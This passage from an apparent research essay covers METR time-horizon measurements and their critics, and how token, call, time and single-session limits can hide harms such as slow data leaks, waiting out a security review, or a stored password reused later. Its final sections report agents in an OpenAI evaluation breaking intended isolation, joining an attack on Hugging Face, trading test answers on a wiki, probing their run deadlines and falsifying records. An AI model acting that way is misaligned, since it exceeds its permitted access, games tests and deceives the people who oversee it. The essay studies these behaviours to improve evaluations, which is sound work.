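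METR's human times don't always separate working from waiting. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task, and Kwa and colleagues rate all of these tasks at eight hours. Several involve training a model, so the rating includes any time a person spent waiting for training during the session. For most other tasks, the rating is based on how long people's attempts lasted. People earned bonuses for finishing quickly, which discouraged idling but couldn't remove a wait that the task required.

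Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The researchers give no such figure for waiting, but it is probably a small part of most ratings, since the tasks usually fit into one working session and their environments rarely change unless someone acts. For longer periods, they clearly leave out idle time. They count a month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock.

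Rating the example at 20 minutes also has a drawback, because an agent must still choose when to check the job and remember what the result was for, and agents had trouble with this in several of the waiting tests. Evaluators could give agents two versions of the same task, one with a job that takes a minute and one with a job that takes six hours. Both would have a labor time of 20 minutes, so the difference in success rates would show how much difficulty the wait adds.

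### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three eight-hour working days for a person.

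If this rate continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167, a working month, in about nine and a half months. That would be around September 2027, well before the mid-2028 to mid-2031 range that Kwa and colleagues projected from the older trend. Reaching the 730 hours of a calendar month would take about 17 months, so a forecast of "month-long" AI depends heavily on whether nights and weekends count.

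The update also tested judgment, with less impressive results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

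The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. A model could excel at 27-hour programming tasks and still choose badly among experiments whose value becomes clear only after a year, because it has had little training on such choices.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

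One criticism is that the horizon depends on which people do the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real problems from their own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better, so METR compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

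Horizon estimates also depend on how researchers treat failed human attempts. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had hired, they measured a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low because the payments encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move on to others. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

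ErnestScribbler also estimates that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon also doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is hard to rule out. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

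Estimates of individual models' horizons became very uncertain as those horizons approached the length of the longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An analysis for METR found that leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

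In the same analysis, counting all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. The original curve was fairly flat to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long ones. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

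Another problem is that equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's clarifications agree that a flexible curve would be better, but say the original task set was too small to fit one well.

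The most serious dispute is about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. He estimates newer models' METR horizons from their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. For the best models in September 2026, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

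METR had already warned against assuming that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and horizons differ between fields. In an earlier METR study, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR also confirmed that a person could complete each of its original tasks, but some requests inside a company may be impossible. A ratio of 133 therefore combines differences in the tasks, the definition of success and the models' ability.

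Those differences could explain a constant gap more easily than a growing one. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests that the trend would carry over to real work after a delay. Naam argues that the gap widened between June and October 2026. His evidence covers only a few months, but it comes from work that people wanted done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a smaller test on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none of six models met the group's standard for an employee.

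### Harms that an evaluation's limits can hide

METR prioritizes measuring models when the results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the dangers it worries about most depend on those skills. But a harmful plan can take a long time even if the work involved would take a person little time, so a model with a short time horizon might still be able to carry it out.

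An evaluation also needs a stopping point. For example, a test might cover only one session and end after a million tokens, 1,000 tool calls or eight hours, whichever comes first. The table compares three hypothetical harms with these limits.

| Harm | Tokens | Calls | Elapsed time | Sessions | Limits that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks 10,000 customer records, one per call | 2 million | 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 1 | Tokens and calls |
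| An agent waits for a 30-day security review to end, then misuses its access | 2,000 | 5 | 30 days | 1 | Time-out |
| An agent saves a password in a file, and a later session uses it to break into an account | 20,000 | 40 | 3 hours | 2 | Single session |

#### Many small steps

The test's call limit stops the leak after 1,000 records. If the evaluators raised only that limit, the token limit would stop the leak after 5,000. The evaluators would probably notice 1,000 leaked records, but they might miss a harm whose early steps look innocent, such as a long series of small changes to a company's accounts.

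Evaluators might try to predict the rest of a run from the part they saw. Suppose a single mistake would set off an alarm, and the agent makes the first 1,000 of 10,000 calls without a mistake. Its error rate could still plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 0.3% per call. At 0.001%, it would complete all 10,000 calls without a mistake about 90% of the time. At 0.3%, it would almost never do so. Evaluators who saw only the first 1,000 calls couldn't tell which of these rates the agent had.

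METR limits its runs by tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This check helps evaluators detect harms that take many steps, as long as they rerun the tests that ended too early. A limit on the number of calls is less dependable, because one call could start a script that leaks all 10,000 records. The whole leak could then happen within the test, but evaluators would see it only if they examined what the script did.

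A simulated clock can also end a test before this harm is complete. If each call moves the clock forward by five minutes, as the quickest tools in Vending-Bench do, 10,000 calls take almost 35 simulated days. A 30-day simulation would end before the agent had finished, even though the calls take less than six real hours.

#### Patience

Allowing more tokens or calls wouldn't reveal an agent that waits for a security review to end. The agent makes a few harmless calls, goes to sleep, and is still asleep when the test ends after eight hours, so the evaluators see an unfinished run with no harm in it.

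Removing the time limit might not be enough. Kwa and colleagues list static environments as a limitation of their tasks. In a static test, the security review never ends, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for it. A model that would wait for weeks in a real company could therefore look safe in the test.

Measuring a model's time horizon can't detect this harm either, because a person might need only ten minutes to prepare the plan and carry out the final step. A model with a 20-minute horizon could probably carry out the plan, but it would have no safeguards if its developer added them only above a 40-hour horizon.

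A simulated clock can help evaluators test whether an agent will wait out a security review, provided the review ends on the simulated date and the agent's access still works afterward. The test would miss the harm if the simulation stopped before the review ended, or if jumping ahead skipped the moment when the agent could act. Evaluators can also check what an agent has left scheduled when a test ends. A wake-up call set for the day after a security review deserves attention even if nothing has happened yet.

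Results also depend on how evaluators count unfinished runs. Rein mentions survival analysis, a method from medical research, as a way to use people's failed attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the method records that the task takes that person more than six hours instead of discarding the attempt. Evaluators could do the same with agents. If a run times out at eight hours without harm, they would record only that the agent caused no harm within eight hours, and they would count that run separately from one in which the agent finished its work and shut down.

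#### Stored state

In the third example, both sessions are short and use few tokens. A test of the first session alone ends with a password in a file, which might look like carelessness. In a test of the second session alone, there is no password for the agent to find, so it can't break into the account.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this if every run starts from the same clean state. METR makes six independent runs of each task, which is a good way to estimate how often a model succeeds. But no run can use what an earlier one left behind, so no number of runs would reveal a harm that needs two linked sessions.

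A harm that is rare in two linked sessions can become likely over many. Suppose each session has a 5% chance of saving a password to a file, and each later session has a 20% chance of misusing it. The chance of misuse is only 1% over two sessions (0.05 × 0.2), but about 53% over 20 if the file stays in place. Evaluators who tested only pairs of sessions would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that works on the same computer every day.

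To find such harms, evaluators need to keep the agent's files, notes and background jobs between sessions, and grade the whole series of sessions together. A simulated clock is useful only if moving it forward preserves all of these. If the software restores a clean copy of the computer for each simulated day, the password is lost at the end of the day, and a simulated year provides no more evidence about stored state than a single day.

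## Observations of agents running over hours and days

Many commercial agents keep files, notes and unfinished jobs from one session to the next. They can work while nobody is watching and wait for weeks between actions, which makes it hard to say when a run begins and ends.

### How products wait

The simplest way for a product to wait is to follow a schedule. According to an OpenAI help page, a ChatGPT user can set a finished agent task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. Each run counts against the user's monthly message limit, but the time between runs doesn't. A weekly task uses about 52 messages a year and a daily one 365, although both span the same twelve months.

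OpenAI's workspace agents for teams run in the cloud and keep working while the user is offline. They can start on a schedule or pick up requests from Slack. According to The Decoder, each agent has its own files, tools and memory, and keeps information between sessions.

Runs of several hours are fairly new in consumer products. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) covers the release of ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI said could "stay with a project for hours if needed". A year earlier, according to the article, automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes.

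Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have no obvious stopping point. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot gets its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat. The user can reach the same Dot later through Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps the earlier context. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that a Dot "can work towards your goals 24/7". When the user isn't working with it, the Dot reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help.

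One early tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The Dot's own work may have taken minutes, but it had to wait for his approval, which could have taken days.

An always-on agent doesn't have to run its model continuously. Some harnesses use a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes and 30 seconds per check, a model that finds nothing to do is active for only 24 minutes a day. Background work can still require a lot of computing. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited heavy computing needs as one reason for limiting the first release. OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscribers in December, which it credited to more efficient models.

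### Where a session ends

For the user, a session usually ends when the conversation does. The agent retains only what the harness stores, and the harness may store it after the conversation is over. ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which curates memories from past chats.

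OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale. A note about traveling to Singapore in July describes a past trip by August, or perhaps one planned for next year. The agent needs the note's date to tell which. Even with timestamps, agents in the TicToc tests often misjudged when old information needed checking.

It is also unclear what counts as one run. Suppose a Dot spends 30 seconds checking a user's email every half-hour for 30 days. An engineer who logs each check separately would record 1,440 runs of 30 seconds, while one who logs the Dot's activity as a whole would record a single run of 30 days.

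### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat.

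These figures are elapsed clock time. They include any waiting within a turn, such as for a test to finish, and Anthropic doesn't report that waiting separately. They leave out the gaps between turns, when the agent has stopped and the user may be away.

The way an agent waits can therefore greatly change its measured turn length. In the 40-call example, an agent that sleeps through the six-hour job has one turn of 6 hours 19.5 minutes. If the agent instead ends its turn and the harness wakes it when the job is done, it has two turns totaling about 20 minutes. If a company switched its agents from the first design to the second, its longest turns could disappear even though the agents were doing the same jobs.

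Waiting is probably a small part of most coding turns. In the preliminary runs where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs, more than 80% of the elapsed time went to thinking and writing rather than waiting for tools. The share of time spent waiting could be very different for an agent that trains models or depends on people's replies.

The same work also takes a shorter turn when the model is faster or the agent divides the work among subagents. Anthropic had recently released a mode for Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times faster, so the same run could take less than half as long with no change in how far ahead the model plans.

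Users influence the length of turns too. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. People may have come to trust the product more and given it more ambitious work. New users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

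About 17% of the interruptions came when Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". A waiting agent can look frozen, so some long waits may end only because a person loses patience. But on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic contrasts its longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. In a 42-minute turn, an agent might do work that would take a person several hours.

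Anthropic could examine only single tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models, because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. It had Claude rate a sample of 998,481 calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Checking the health of computer systems at regular intervals averaged 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest of any use, but only 1.1 for risk. You can't tell from such a rating what a check is for. An agent waiting for a security review to end, as in the earlier example, might make the same harmless-looking call every morning for a month.

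The study covers one company's models and ends in early 2026, before Dots existed. Its longest turns are also short compared with some later runs, such as those in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, where many agents ran for several days.

### Pauses in AI Village

AI Village, a project in which leading models work together on computer tasks, has run since April 2025. Its logs include times when agents chose to do nothing. The agents tracked their working time accurately when they had timestamps, but across 6,070 logged pauses, the typical gap between their estimates and the actual time more than doubled.

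We would expect this if agents judge time partly from their own text, since they write nothing while they wait. It also fits AgentTime's finding that estimates get much worse without time cues. But the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and pauses may differ from working time in other ways. Unless it checks a clock, an agent that is off by a factor of two could mistake a six-hour wait for a three-hour one and resume waiting after its job has finished.

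The agents in AI Village also picked up estimates from one another. After an agent saw another's estimate, its own fell within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. Agreement among several agents is therefore weak evidence that their estimate is accurate.

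### Activity that continued across runs

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared information during a security evaluation, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier that year, agents believed to be OpenAI's used a public wiki to trade answers to a timed test, and some tried to find out when their runs would end.

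In both cases, the agents' work continued across the separate runs into which the developer had divided it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the July incident for METR and Redwood Research, describes one agent that passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then organized work by hundreds of others, so a project that began in one run continued in many more.

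The wiki shows the same pattern over a longer period. TechSpot reports that the published data contain 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, from May 11 to July 2. The edits span more than seven weeks but average fewer than five per name. Someone who examined a single run would have seen a few short messages and no sign of how long the exchange had lasted.

It is harder to say whether the incentivized episode, the span over which training pushes a model to optimize, also extended across runs. As with notes between sessions, this depends on how training assigns reward. Training that scores each run separately could still encourage an agent to ask questions, because a useful answer that arrives before the run ends can raise the agent's own score, but it would not encourage the agent to leave notes for runs that start later.

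The July runs were an evaluation, but Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Training may therefore have reinforced some of these habits. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

Some of the July agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This resembles one day's agent giving to the next day's agent in Carlsmith's daily choice. If the sacrifice was real, it would be evidence that the agents cared about more than their own runs.

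However, many of the agents that helped had little to lose. Other agents often recruited those with little budget left, and at least one recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing could no longer score anyway. An agent that expects to fail whatever it does gives up nothing by helping, even if it cares only about its own reward. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they might have been following that habit where nobody wanted it.

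The agents' written reasoning mentions both the expected usefulness of the shared work and a wish to help peers, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. To analyze them, they relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were analyzing.

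OpenAI selected the roughly 1,300 transcripts for signs of involvement in the incident, from an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, so they can't show how a typical agent behaves over several days. The investigators estimate they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, although the cases the investigators found were obvious tests.

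The timing records are especially weak because the transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened, so any estimate of how long an agent waited between two steps depends on their reconstruction. Many runs also stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside them shut them down. We don't know how long those agents would have continued or what they would have done next.

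The public evidence about the wiki consists of page edits and site records. It doesn't include the agents' reasoning, so their motives are even less certain. The data are probably also incomplete, since Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

An agent may have an innocent reason for trying to find out when its run will end, such as needing to know how long it has left to answer in a timed test. But as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, this means that agents can investigate their time limit as well as work within it. An agent that knows it has ten minutes left can submit its answer, but it can also start a job that will keep running after it stops or leave instructions for another run. Removing the clock from its tools won't reliably prevent this if the agent can still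 observe something outside its run that reveals the time.
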